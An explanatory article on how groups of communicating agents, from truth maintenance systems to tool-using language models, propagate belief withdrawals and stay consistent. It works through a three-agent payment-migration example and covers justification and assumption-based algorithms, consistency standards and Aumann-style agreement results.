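# Spreading Belief Revisions Among Communicating Agents and Keeping the Group Consistent

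## What can go wrong when an agent changes its mind

Belief revision among communicating agents is the problem of keeping a group's information consistent when part of it turns out to be wrong. An agent here is a program, such as a rule-based expert system or a large language model with tools and a memory, that holds information, draws conclusions from it and exchanges messages with other agents. Once agents share conclusions, several of them can base their plans on one agent's mistake, and correcting it at the source does not correct the copies the others hold.

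Research on the problem grew out of two separate traditions. Truth maintenance systems record the reasons for each belief so that they can drop a conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. Huhns and Bridgeland (1991), in *Multiagent truth maintenance*, gave an algorithm that does this for a group of agents. Logicians asked which changes of belief are rational, and Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, still treated the two as distinct literatures. The problem has returned in a messier form with teams of language models, because most of what they "believe" is text.

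### Three agents and a payment service

Suppose three agents are moving a company's billing job to a newer version of a payment interface. Reader, which looks things up, reads on a web page that the payment service accepts version-2 requests (P) and tells Planner. Planner concludes that the billing job can move to version 2 (D) and tells Operator, which runs the systems. Operator now plans to shut down the version-1 link (S). Reader then notices that the page described a test server and withdraws P.

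An announcement is a message in which an agent tells others that it holds, changes or withdraws a belief. Reader has sent two and Planner one. A justification is a recorded reason for a belief that lists the beliefs it rests on. Planner's justification for D lists P and the rule "if P then D", and S in turn rests on D. If P is withdrawn, D loses its only justification, and then so does S. This is a cascade, a chain in which one agent's change of belief forces changes in others. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, gives an everyday example in which a patient books a dentist on a friend's recommendation and the friend then stops believing in the dentist's reputation. The recommendation no longer holds, so the patient loses the reason for the appointment.

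In a harder variant of the example, Operator has already made a successful live trial call (T), which supports D on its own. The cascade should then stop at D, so Operator can keep both D and S. Planner has not been told about T, so it has no reason to believe D unless Operator supplies one. An agent that deletes everything downstream of P would discard a sound conclusion.

Reader did nothing dishonest. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, study assertions that were sincere when made but later turned out to be mistaken, such as a legal assistant's advice that a client has 30 days to appeal when the rule allows 15. They prove that a duty of honesty that applies only at the moment of speaking never requires a correction, so an agent programmed never to send what it disbelieves could leave Planner believing P indefinitely. They add a second duty, not to let the addressee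 go on believing what the speaker has stopped believing.

Withdrawing P is also different from denying it. Reader has not learned that the real service rejects version 2. It has only lost its reason for thinking otherwise. A withdrawal takes a claim back without asserting the opposite, whereas a revision takes in a new claim and adjusts the old beliefs to stay consistent with it. The two are related by a formula known as the Levi identity, which van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, give as

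T ∗ φ = (T − ¬φ) + φ

Here T is the agent's set of beliefs, ∗ is revision, − is withdrawal and + is plain addition. If Reader later found documentation showing that the service refuses version 2, it would first withdraw P and then add not-P. Until then, correcting another agent with the "disconfirm" message from the FIPA agent-communication standard would overstate Reader's position, because the sender of that message must believe the claim is false.

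A withdrawal can also arrive too late. If Operator has already shut down the link, dropping S from its plans will not bring the link back. Singh notes that truth maintenance in general can undo reasoning steps but not actions. Icard and colleagues consider a version of the legal example in which the appeal period has already expired. They find that a theory based only on consequences no longer requires the correction, though their added duty of honesty still does.

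### What counts as a belief

For an agent built on logic, a belief is a sentence. As van Benthem and Smets explain, the standard theory, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, takes the whole set of sentences to be logically closed. An agent that believes P and "if P then D" therefore already believes D, whether or not it has worked that out. An agent that wants to withdraw P cannot simply delete it if other sentences still entail it. It must also remove some of those sentences until the rest no longer entail P, and there is no unique way to choose which. Truth maintenance defines belief more narrowly. Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) count as beliefs only assumptions and what an agent has deduced from other beliefs, so each deduced belief can be traced back to its reasons.

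A probabilistic agent assigns P a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Planner starts at 0.5 and treats Reader's message as nine times as likely if P is true as if it is false. Its probability rises to 0.9. If Reader withdraws the message, Planner should divide out the factor of nine and return to 0.5, or to wherever its other evidence would have left it. It should not drop to 0.1, which would count the loss of evidence for P as evidence against it. Planner can divide out the factor only if it recorded how much Reader's message contributed.

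When a language-model agent changes its mind, it is less obvious what there is to take back. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines belief as an engineering abstraction, an evidence-based commitment that the system stores, updates and uses to guide its actions. It does not claim that models have beliefs as people do. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) represents such a commitment as a triple of content, justifications and time of derivation. In many systems, though, P is just a line in Planner's context, and the withdrawal is a later line that leaves the first in place. The model has to work out how the later line affects the earlier one, and it can get this wrong. In one example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), two models were told that a candidate had lost its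 priority and eliminated it altogether, although it still had the highest score.

There is some evidence that "belief" is an apt word here. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave each model 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in settings ranging from kidney-disease screening to the party game Werewolf. It then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, the number ranked the cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. The number also shifted as a model reasoned, so a running instance can hold a different belief from the base model, and Planner and Operator could disagree about P even if they were copies of one model.

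### How a group gets out of step

The simplest problem is a direct contradiction between two agents, which anyone can see by comparing their beliefs. For example, Reader finds the service's own documentation and comes to believe not-P, while Planner still believes P.

An agent can also keep a conclusion after dropping the only reason for it. For example, Planner may receive Reader's withdrawal of P and drop P, but leave D in its plan. Or Planner may drop both and tell nobody, so Operator carries on with S. If Operator has never heard of P, sending it a copy of Reader's withdrawal won't help, and another agent has to tell it that D has been dropped.

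Agents can also act on different versions of a claim. He and Yu list "stale evidence" among the faults of agent systems, where an agent reads a shared log that has since been updated. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a steel order priced from a quote for version 3 of a beam after the designers have moved to version 4. This state is harder to spot than a contradiction. After Reader withdraws P, it holds neither P nor not-P, while Planner still holds P. These beliefs are consistent, so a search for contradictions will not find the missed withdrawal. The damage can still be large. Heng tested agents on telecom support tasks in which something quietly undid a change the agent had already made. Agents with ordinary policy checks on each call scored 0.07 out of 1, while agents whose software notified them of the reversal scored 1.00.

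Agents may also be wrong about each other. Reader may assume that Planner has dropped P because Reader sent the withdrawal, when the message never arrived. Common knowledge would rule this out: everyone knows the claim, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The proceedings of the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) trace the concept to the philosopher David Lewis. One unacknowledged message does not create common knowledge. Language models also make errors about what others know. The error categories in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), an experiment on coordination games, include misstating what a partner knows and misstating what the partner knows about the model itself. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that agents still fail to track other agents' knowledge and roles even in systems with carefully specified roles.

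The last kind of trouble appears only in combination. Let p be "the service accepts version 2" and q be "the billing job can move". Reader holds p. Planner holds "if p then q". Operator holds not-q, perhaps because the billing software can only write version-1 requests. Now compare them two at a time:

- Reader and Planner can both be right, if p and q are both true.
- Reader and Operator can both be right, if p is true and q false.
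- Planner and Operator can both be right, if p and q are both false.

The claims p, "if p then q" and "not q" are consistent in pairs but cannot all be true, because the first two imply q. A group whose agents hold these claims can therefore pass every pairwise check and still be inconsistent. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) calls such a set a minimal unsatisfiable subset, meaning that its claims cannot all be true but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The paper proves that such failures exist at every scale. The proof is like a timetable with one slot too few, where each claim requires two particular jobs to run in different slots. Any two of these claims can be satisfied together, but the full set cannot.

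How far this defeats pairwise checking depends on what the check does. If two agents only ask whether their claims contradict, all three pairs pass. But if Reader gives p to Planner, and Planner derives q and compares it with Operator's not-q, the contradiction shows up immediately. This works because the agents form a chain, in which Reader and Planner both deal with p, Planner and Operator both deal with q, and Reader and Operator have no subject in common. Heng cites a theorem from database theory that this more thorough kind of pairwise agreement is enough exactly when the overlaps form a tree, and a chain is a tree. It can fail when the overlaps form a loop, as when three agents must satisfy A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, with each requirement between a different pair. No agent can rule out any value for its neighbour, so they have nothing to pass along, even though the three requirements cannot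 all hold. It does help if agents exchange the values they have settled on instead of the values they consider possible. Checking larger groups does not solve the problem in general, because for any size k there are inconsistent sets of claims in which every k claims are consistent.

The loops also occur in experiments. When Heng had agents with partial views merge lists of equivalent terms, 9 of 40 merges wrongly treated two distinct things as the same. The pairwise check flagged none of these errors, but a check of the whole network removed all nine.

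### Local and shared consistency

Two standards recur in the literature on groups. Local consistency means that each agent's own beliefs contain no contradiction and have proper support. Shared consistency means that agents that share a claim give it the same status. Huhns and Bridgeland's algorithm guarantees both, but beliefs that an agent doesn't share need only be locally consistent. A stricter standard, which Singh calls global consistency, requires that all the agents' beliefs, taken together, contain no contradiction. Singh considers that much integration unworkable in open settings.

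The standards catch different faults:

| State of the group | Local | Shared | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader holds not-P, Planner holds P | passes | fails | fails |
| Everyone has dropped P, Planner and Operator keep D | fails | passes | passes |
| Reader has withdrawn P, Planner has not heard | passes | fails | passes |
| Planner has dropped P, Reader thinks it has not | passes | passes | passes |
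| Reader holds p, Planner "if p then q", Operator not-q | passes | passes | fails |

None of the tests catch Reader's mistake about Planner because they compare only claims about the payment service. Van Benthem and Smets point out that standard AGM theory has the same gap, since it leaves out beliefs about beliefs.

The choice of standard makes a practical difference in the trial-call variant. Under shared consistency, Planner and Operator must agree about D, and since Operator has a valid reason of its own, Planner can go on holding D on Operator's word. Malheiro and colleagues chose a looser rule, under which agents may differ about the same fact as long as each has a justification, so Planner may drop D while Operator keeps it. Their system therefore needs an extra rule for questions put to the whole group, such as whether the billing job can move. Under that rule, a fact holds if at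 least one agent has reason to believe it and none has found it to be part of a contradiction.

### What full agreement costs

Malheiro and colleagues settled for the looser rule to limit message traffic. To agree completely at all times, agents would have to broadcast every relevant change to every agent concerned. In a group of ten, a single change would take nine messages, plus more whenever a recipient drew a consequence and broadcast it. Computation grows too. Doyle, writing about large distributed plans, objects that enforcing consistency globally may mean reconsidering every belief at each step.

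Keeping agents consistent also doesn't ensure that their beliefs are true. Before Reader looked at the page a second time, the three agents agreed on everything and each belief had its justification, yet P had no basis. Such agreement on false beliefs is common among language models. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed from the start, and found that 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks. Agents can also reach a wrong consensus through discussion. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that, of 1,963 questions on which agents initially disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

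Disagreement is often the only sign that a correction is due. In the p and q case, a rule that made Operator adopt its colleagues' view would make the group fully consistent but remove the one belief that pointed to the problem. For a related reason, He and Yu object to forcing identical states on language-model agents. They argue that this destroys the variety of reasoning that makes several agents worth having, though their evidence for a looser kind of agreement comes only from simulation. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found failures to recover or correct in 94.9% of 3,211 group discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Errors alone did not set these discussions apart, since 91.2% of a sample of successful ones also contained at least one. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes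 two ways a group can reach a wrong consensus. Either the agents that disagree keep quiet, or they speak up but the others have already committed to an answer and don't change it.

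## Recording reasons so that a withdrawal can be traced

When Reader withdraws P, something has to work out that D and S depended on it. An agent that stored only its conclusions would have to redo all its reasoning to find these dependencies. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, proposed giving this job to a separate component, the truth maintenance system. The main program draws conclusions, while the component records part of the proof behind each one and uses these records to keep the program's beliefs up to date.

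### Nodes, labels and justifications

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) set out the version that most later work starts from. Each belief is a node labeled IN if the program currently believes it and OUT if it does not. An OUT belief is not necessarily false. P and not-P have separate nodes, which the system treats as unrelated until someone adds a justification leading from the pair to a special contradiction node.

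A justification names two groups of nodes. Those in its in-list have to be IN for it to count, and those in its out-list have to be OUT. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* gives the rule for a correct labelling:

- A justification is valid if and only if its whole in-list is IN and its whole out-list is OUT.
- A node is IN if and only if it is a premise, an assumption that the program has switched on, or the conclusion of a valid justification.

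The out-list lets an agent record a default. Reader believed P because of the text of the web page (W) and the absence of any sign that the page described a test server (X). So P's justification has W in its in-list and X in its out-list. When Reader learns X, P loses its support, but W stays IN because Reader did find that text on the page.

If we put all three agents' beliefs in one network for now and leave out the rule "if P then D", which nobody doubts, the labels are as follows.

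| Node | Reason on file | Before | After X, no trial call | After X, with trial call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: the page reports that version 2 works | premise | IN | IN | IN |
| X: the page describes a test server | none at first, then a premise | OUT | IN | IN |
| P: the service accepts version 2 | W is IN and X is OUT | IN | OUT | OUT |
| T: a live trial call succeeded | premise, in the last column only | absent | absent | IN |
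| D: the billing job can move | P is IN, or T is IN | IN | OUT | IN |
| S: shut down the version-1 link | D is IN | IN | OUT | IN |

To get from the "before" column to the others, the system follows a routine that *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lays out. Without the trial call it goes like this:

1. Reader adds a justification for X. The system lists X and everything downstream of it, which is P, D and S. It notes their present labels and then blanks all four.
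2. X now has a valid justification, so it becomes IN.
3. P's only justification needs X to be OUT, so P becomes OUT.
4. D's only justification needs P to be IN, so D becomes OUT, and S follows it.

With the trial call, the first three steps are the same. At the fourth, D's first justification fails but its second, which rests on T, is still valid. D becomes IN again, and so does S. The new labels differ from the old ones only for X and P, so Operator has nothing to cancel.

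The system deletes no justifications, so if Reader later finds that it misread the page's footer and removes X, then P, D and S come back without anyone deriving them again. This saving was a large part of the original appeal. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) gives a toy puzzle with three two-valued variables. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations and ordinary backtracking takes 14, eight of which are avoidable if the program tracks dependencies.

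The recorded reasons also help when a contradiction node becomes IN, because the system can follow justifications back to the assumptions responsible, though it cannot determine which of them to give up. In a philosophers' example repeated by Temple University, a detective believes that Abbott, Babbitt or Cabot committed a murder, and then finds an alibi for each. The network can identify the four beliefs that conflict, but someone still has to decide whether to doubt an alibi or look for a fourth suspect.

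### Storing assumptions instead of labels

De Kleer objected that this design can hold only one set of beliefs at a time. To find out what would follow if the trial call had been a fluke, the program must relabel the network, look, and relabel it back. De Kleer's assumption-based system attaches to each belief the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let a be "the page describes the live service" and b be "the trial call reached the live service". The file then reads:

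- P holds under {a}.
- D holds under {a} or {b}.
- S holds under {a} or {b}.

When Reader gives up a, no labels need to change. The group no longer accepts any of P's sets, but D and S still have {b}. Without the trial call, {b} would not have been recorded, and the group would have lost all three beliefs. Finding out whether a belief survives a change only requires checking whether one set contains another.

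The system can also hold contradictory evidence at the same time. If Planner finds documentation that rules out version 2, then not-P holds under c, "the documentation is current", and a and c cannot both be right. The system records {a, c} as a "nogood" and removes every set of assumptions that contains both, but it keeps conclusions that need only one of the two, with their assumptions attached. A system like Doyle's would have to choose between P and not-P before continuing.

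The number of possible sets grows exponentially, since n assumptions have 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for 30 assumptions. In practice, the system stores fewer sets by dropping any that contains a nogood or a smaller set already sufficient for the same belief, but the worst case is still exponential.

### Two agents that hold each other up

So far a single system could see every justification. When each agent keeps its own file, a belief can outlive all its evidence.

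Suppose Operator includes D in its daily status message, and Planner records that message as a second reason for D. Operator has no trial call, so its reason for D is that Planner told it. Then Reader withdraws P. Planner's first reason fails, but it keeps D because Operator still holds it. Operator also checks its reason and finds that Planner still holds D, so neither agent drops D and the shutdown goes ahead.

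Both agents have applied the labelling rule correctly. With P gone, the rule only requires that Planner's D be IN exactly when Operator's is. Two labellings meet that requirement, one with both IN and one with both OUT. A further condition, that beliefs be well-founded, excludes the first. Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, define this as allowing no set of beliefs to depend on one another. One way to check it is to start from the premises and mark IN only what they support, then what those beliefs support, and so on. This process never reaches either copy of D, so both are OUT. To avoid the same circular support, Doyle's routine blanks every affected node before relabelling, since an old label could otherwise serve as evidence for itself.

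Planner cannot run this check on its own. Its file says "Operator holds D", and it would say exactly the same if Operator had made the trial call. In that case Planner should keep D, and in the other it should drop it, but nothing in Planner's memory differs between the two. No amount of care on Planner's part helps. Either Operator's reason has to come along with the claim, or the two agents have to settle the label of D together. (The same echo can also make weak evidence look strong, if Planner counts Operator's message as fresh support.)

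### Relabelling across several agents

Huhns and Bridgeland's algorithm takes the joint approach. As Huhns and Stephens describe it, each agent gives a claim one of three statuses. A claim is INTERNAL if the agent believes it and has its own valid justification, EXTERNAL if the agent believes it because another agent asserted it, and OUT if the agent does not believe it. A claim that agents have communicated must be INTERNAL to at least one of the agents that believe it. In the case above, D would be EXTERNAL to both Planner and Operator once P is gone, so both must drop it.

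Because several agents maintain the status of a shared claim, no single one of them is generally free to change it. Adding or removing a justification starts a joint procedure:

1. Unlabel some beliefs, including the changed one and presumably its consequences. A shared claim that loses its label in one agent loses it in every agent that shares it.
2. Choose labels for all the unlabelled shared claims.
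3. Have each affected agent label its private beliefs to fit. If any agent fails, go back and try other labels for the shared claims, or unlabel a different set of beliefs.

The procedure tries to involve as few agents and change as few beliefs as it can, so it starts small and widens only after a failure. When Reader learns X, the first attempt relabels only Reader's private beliefs. It fails because P is still marked as believed and no agent has a valid reason for it. The next attempt unlabels P in Reader and Planner, D in Planner and Operator, and S. P has to be OUT. Without the trial call, D can't be INTERNAL to any agent, so D and S go OUT as well. With the trial call, D is INTERNAL to Operator, and Planner may keep D as EXTERNAL, in which case Planner's belief now depends on Operator.

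Huhns and Stephens give an example that takes three attempts. Two agents share one claim, and one of them receives a new justification for a private belief. The first attempt unlabels two beliefs and fails. The second unlabels five, counting each agent's copy of the shared claim, and also fails. No shared beliefs remain downstream, so the agents go upstream as well and unlabel seven. This attempt succeeds, with two beliefs IN and the rest OUT.

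Huhns and Bridgeland say the algorithm guarantees local and shared consistency. They also call it complete, meaning that if a consistent state exists, it "will either find it or report failure". Taken literally, that definition would count an algorithm as complete even if it reported failure every time. Huhns and Stephens say more clearly that the algorithm reports the network as inconsistent only when labelling has failed and nothing is left to unlabel.

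The INTERNAL condition, as stated, allows circular justifications. Suppose Operator puts version 2 on its list of approved interfaces (E) because of D, and Planner has a rule that a job can move to any approved interface. D is INTERNAL to Planner, which derives it from E, and E is INTERNAL to Operator, which derives it from D. Each shared claim has an agent with a justification for it, but once P is gone, the two claims support only each other. To catch this, the agents have to trace the chain of justifications through both their files.

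The amount of work depends mostly on the second step. Ten unlabelled shared claims can be believed or not in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case every affected agent must relabel its beliefs for each combination. Doulamis and Gray (1996), in *Multiagent reason maintenance and group adaptability*, reduce the work by trying the most promising labels first. They keep a history of earlier relabelling efforts and use it to estimate how hard it will be for a given group to agree. This speeds up the typical case, though their evidence is one implementation and an example.

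The shape of the network matters more. Dechter and Dechter (1994) show that if the network is singly connected, so that at most one path joins any two points, agents can revise beliefs and maintain consistency in time proportional to the size of the knowledge base. The billing example has this shape, and labels can pass along the chain. Even in singly connected networks, the assumption-based version of the task remains exponential, although with a smaller exponent.

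### When no labelling works

A group can also record reasons that no labelling satisfies. Suppose Operator's rule is to shut down the version-1 link (S) unless some job still needs it (N). Planner's rule is that whenever a shutdown is planned, the archive job must make a last export over the version-1 link, so some job needs it. S therefore has N in its out-list, and N has S in its in-list. There are four ways to label the pair:

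- With both IN, S has no valid reason, because N should be OUT.
- With S IN and N OUT, N ought to be IN, because a shutdown is planned.
- With S OUT and N IN, N has no valid reason.
- With both OUT, S ought to be IN, because no job needs the link.

Two agents that updated their beliefs only by exchanging messages would keep reversing each other. The algorithm instead stops and reports that the network is inconsistent. No agent has asserted a contradiction and each rule is sensible by itself, so the fix is to rewrite a rule, for instance by having Operator ignore jobs that exist only because of the shutdown.

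Sometimes more than one labelling is consistent. If Planner will run the migration unless Operator does, and Operator will run it unless Planner does, then it is consistent for either one to run it alone. But if each agent picks a labelling separately, both may run the migration, or neither. This is a good reason to choose the labels of shared claims jointly, as the algorithm does.

### Letting agents differ

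Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira (1994) built their system on de Kleer's design, partly because justification-based systems can stop at a circularity they cannot resolve or leave nodes without a label. An agent in their system revises its own deductions. It stores what it receives from another agent as a bare assumption, which it switches on or off as messages arrive. These messages contain the claim and its status but not the assumptions behind it.

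An agent that receives a message about a claim follows any change announced by the agent it has recorded as the claim's owner. If any agent reports that a claim is part of a contradiction, the recipient accepts this, and the agent that found the contradiction becomes the new owner. The recipient will also start believing a claim on another agent's word. But if an agent that does not own a claim announces that it no longer believes the claim, the recipient does nothing.

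Reader owns P, so its withdrawal of P reaches Planner, which drops P and then D and informs Operator. Without the trial call, Operator drops D and S, but with the call, Operator has deduced D itself and keeps it. D's status at Operator has not changed, so the rules don't require Operator to send anything back, and Planner goes on without D until someone asks.

Disagreement between agents is welcome in some tasks. In *Distributed Belief Revision*, Malheiro, Oliveira and Jennings describe two agents looking for a fault in a network, where one has good reason to believe it is in region 1 and the other in region 2.

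The weak point is circular support. Malheiro and colleagues say that their system ensures well-foundedness only within each agent, and that sending the underlying assumptions would allow agents to check each other's foundations. In the loop between D and Operator's approved list, Planner stores E as an assumption, so D still has support from E when P is withdrawn. Because D's status has not changed, Planner sends no message, and Operator never reconsiders E. In *Improving Assumption based Distributed Belief Revision*, Malheiro and Oliveira (1995) defend leaving the assumptions out because it keeps communication low. They do tighten one rule: when an agent finds a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, it sends that set to every agent for which it may be relevant. Ordinary differences over whether to believe a claim remain local.

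The choice of target depends on what the group will do with the claim. Joint labelling suits a claim on which several agents will act together, or on which one will act irreversibly. D is such a claim because Operator will cut a link based on it. The group also has to be small enough for joint relabelling to be practical and, as Singh (2018) points out in *Multiagent Systems*, its agents must be cooperative and use the same representation. Local justification is better for competing diagnoses, for large groups, and for agents that belong to different organisations and will not open their files to each other. A group can use both, as Malheiro and Oliveira do. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, add a test for large plans: a part should be revised only if finding and revising it has a higher expected value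 than carrying on with it unchanged. Correcting D before a shutdown easily passes this test, but correcting a note about D in a finished report may not.

### Agents that keep no justifications

All of this assumes that each agent records its reasons as it works, which language-model agents mostly don't do. For example, Planner may have written "version 2 is fine, so billing can move" somewhere in a long conversation, and the link from P to D exists only in that sentence.

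He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, try to recover the links from the conversation. A language model called the Interpreter classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations: making an observation, putting forward a hypothesis, supporting a hypothesis, undermining one, revising an earlier claim, introducing a new consideration, settling a question or asking one. It also identifies the claims involved. An ordinary program then updates a map that records each claim, which earlier records it rests on, who is committed to it, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

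In the billing case, the map would record P with no supports, D as resting on P, and S as resting on D. Reader's correction marks P as abandoned. Before an agent sends a new message that relies on S, the program follows the links back from S to D and then to P, finds that P has been abandoned, and flags the message as ungrounded. To find out what a withdrawal affects, it follows the links the other way, from P to D and then to S. Neither search needs a language model, and the time each takes grows at most in proportion to the number of records and links.

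Unlike Doyle's scheme, the map passes a claim only if every record it rests on still stands. If Operator's trial call enters the map as further support for the existing record of D, then D rests on both P and T, and withdrawing P flags D even though T alone would be enough. D survives only if the trial call produces a separate record that asserts D again with T as its support. This rule also helps with the circle. If Planner's D rests on P and on Operator's D, and Operator's D rests on Planner's, the program flags both when P is withdrawn because both have a path back to P. But if Operator merely repeats that the job can move, and the Interpreter files this as an observation, the new record has no supports, so the withdrawal of P will never reach it.

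So the result depends on how well the Interpreter reads the conversation, which the tests of withdrawal do not measure. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers debug a failing payment system, and asked four questions about which conclusions would fall if a given observation were withdrawn. Following the links all the way gave the correct set for all four questions, while looking only one step downstream gave it for one. On 64 cases from 16 files in an existing benchmark, following the links all the way was right on all 64, and looking one step downstream was right on 13. In both tests the program started from the correct links. This makes a perfect score close to guaranteed, because the paper proves that following the links all the way returns exactly the records with a path to the withdrawn one. The scores confirm that indirect dependents are common and that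 the code works.

Four questions are a very small sample. A method that was right only 47% of the time would get all four right about one time in twenty. On the 64 benchmark cases, GPT-4o did just as well as the graph when shown only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, identifying the right set every time. Given the full file of about 51,000 tokens, it was right on 61 cases and flagged one step too many in each of the other three. On these cases, the graph mainly adds speed. A withdrawal query takes under half a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

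The Interpreter itself did less well on the debugging conversation. With full definitions and a running summary of the map, the best of four models, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. On the four turns where a claim changed standing or a new consideration came in, it scored 0.83 and got the complete set of operations right only 30% of the time, compared with 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrections depend on these turns, because a missed revision leaves P marked as active and a missed link means the withdrawal of P can't be traced to D. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but that would need testing.

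He and colleagues also ran larger experiments to test whether the map helps a model answer questions after facts have changed. On 930 logic problems, each with seven successive edits, GPT-4o answered all seven follow-up questions correctly 16.1% of the time by itself, 24.2% with a system that retrieves relevant passages, and 34.8% with the verifier. On a benchmark of numbered facts, more than a third of which later change, accuracy on questions that need several facts was 4–13% with retrieval and 64–74% with the verifier. These figures use updates that the benchmarks supply in structured form, but the results barely changed when the Interpreter worked from raw text. On the logic problems, the Interpreter registered the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases.

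Those benchmarks state their changes explicitly, though, which working agents often fail to do. The test closest to ordinary talk used 20 long conversations, with another language model grading the answers. The verifier did slightly better than retrieval when an answer depended on something the speakers had later revised, scoring 0.249 against 0.202. When nothing had changed, the two scored about the same, at 0.347 for the verifier and 0.353 for retrieval.

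In the debugging conversation, all three engineers hear every utterance, so one map can hold everything. Reader, Planner and Operator instead send each other separate messages, and the trial call may appear only in Operator's logs. Unless someone routes all the messages and logs through the Interpreter, the map has the same gap as Planner's own file, and whether D is kept depends on what Operator puts in its message.

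## What to put in the announcement

Reader can announce its conclusion from the web page, "the service accepts version 2", or a probability, "80% that the service accepts version 2". It can describe the evidence, a page with a report of a successful version-2 request. It can also attach an origin label to the evidence, such as W, which identifies the original observation and stays with the evidence when other agents pass it on. Longer messages take more resources to send, but the receiver can more easily undo their effects on its beliefs.

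A bare conclusion takes the least communication but is the hardest message to retract. Operator has to guess how far to trust it, and if it records P as certain, no later evidence can lower that probability. Evidence that divides the odds by 4 would bring odds of 4 to 1 back to even, but certainty means infinite odds, which stay infinite after the division. Sending a probability instead avoids this problem, and the theory of how agents exchange probabilities is well developed.

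### Reaching agreement with numbers alone

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two agents start with the same prior probabilities, and their later probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those later probabilities are equal, even if the agents have learned different things.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a short proof. The proof starts with the smallest set of possible states that both agents commonly know to contain the true one. Reader's possible observations divide this set into groups. Since Reader's probability q is common knowledge, Reader would have arrived at q in every group. The probability of the event across the whole set is an average over the groups, so it is also q. The same reasoning with Planner's observations shows that it equals Planner's probability, so the two agents' probabilities are the same.

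The theorem assumes a shared prior, updating by Bayes' rule, and common knowledge of what each agent might have observed. It also assumes that agents learn only truths, so in Liang's framework Reader could never have "learned" P from a page about a test server. The framework can still describe the case if Reader learned that the page contains certain text. That remains true after Reader notices its mistake, and the discovery about the test server is then further information. This is a reason to record and send observations instead of conclusions.

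Aumann's result does not explain how the probabilities become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that announcing them is enough. If two agents share a prior, each has finitely many possible observations, and they take turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them, they eventually agree. According to Liang, this takes fewer steps than the total number of observations the two agents could have made.

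Liang's example of such a conversation has nine equally likely states and asks whether the true one is 3 or 4. Bob can tell only whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Carly can tell only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The true state is 1, so Bob announces a probability of 1/3 and Carly 1/2. Neither announcement changes the other agent's estimate, so both repeat their numbers. Carly can then rule out state 4, because if Bob had known the state was in 4–6, he would have concluded from her 1/2 that it was 4 and become certain. She moves to 1/3.

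Repeating an estimate can therefore convey new information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two agents with different estimates can each repeat their own for any chosen number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Software that saves traffic by not resending unchanged estimates would have to let the receiver distinguish "no change" from a lost message. Matching estimates also don't prove that the agents have finished revising. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two economists, gives an example in which two perfectly rational agents announce 1/4 four times between them and then both move to 3/4.

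Reaching approximate agreement need not take an impractically long conversation. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives a procedure that brings two agents' estimates within ε of each other after on the order of 1/ε² messages, however much each agent knows. Getting within 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred messages. The result extends to three or more agents.

### Agreement that wastes information

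The agreed number can be much worse than the one the agents would reach by sharing what they know. Suppose the billing job sends its requests in one of two formats, JSON or XML, and the version-2 service reads only one of the two. The four combinations are equally likely:

| State | Service reads | Billing job sends | Will the move work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | JSON | JSON | yes |
| 2 | JSON | XML | no |
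| 3 | XML | JSON | no |
| 4 | XML | XML | yes |

Reader knows which format the service reads, so it can tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. Operator knows which format the job sends, so it can tell states 1 and 3 from states 2 and 4. The move works in states 1 and 4. In every state, Reader and Operator each assign probability one half to the move working. They announce these numbers, find that they agree, and stop. If each had announced the format it knew instead, both would have known whether the move works.

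Liang uses this four-state structure to show that agents can agree without reaching the conclusion their pooled information supports. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the same example with coins, in which two people each flip a coin in private and the question is whether the results differ.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe such cases as rare and prove that, with probability 1, the exchange takes the agents in one step to the answer they would reach by pooling. We can see why by making state 1 slightly more likely, at 28%, and the others 24% each. Reader's probability is now 0.28/0.52, or about 54%, if the service reads JSON, and exactly 50% if it reads XML, so Operator can work out the format from the number.

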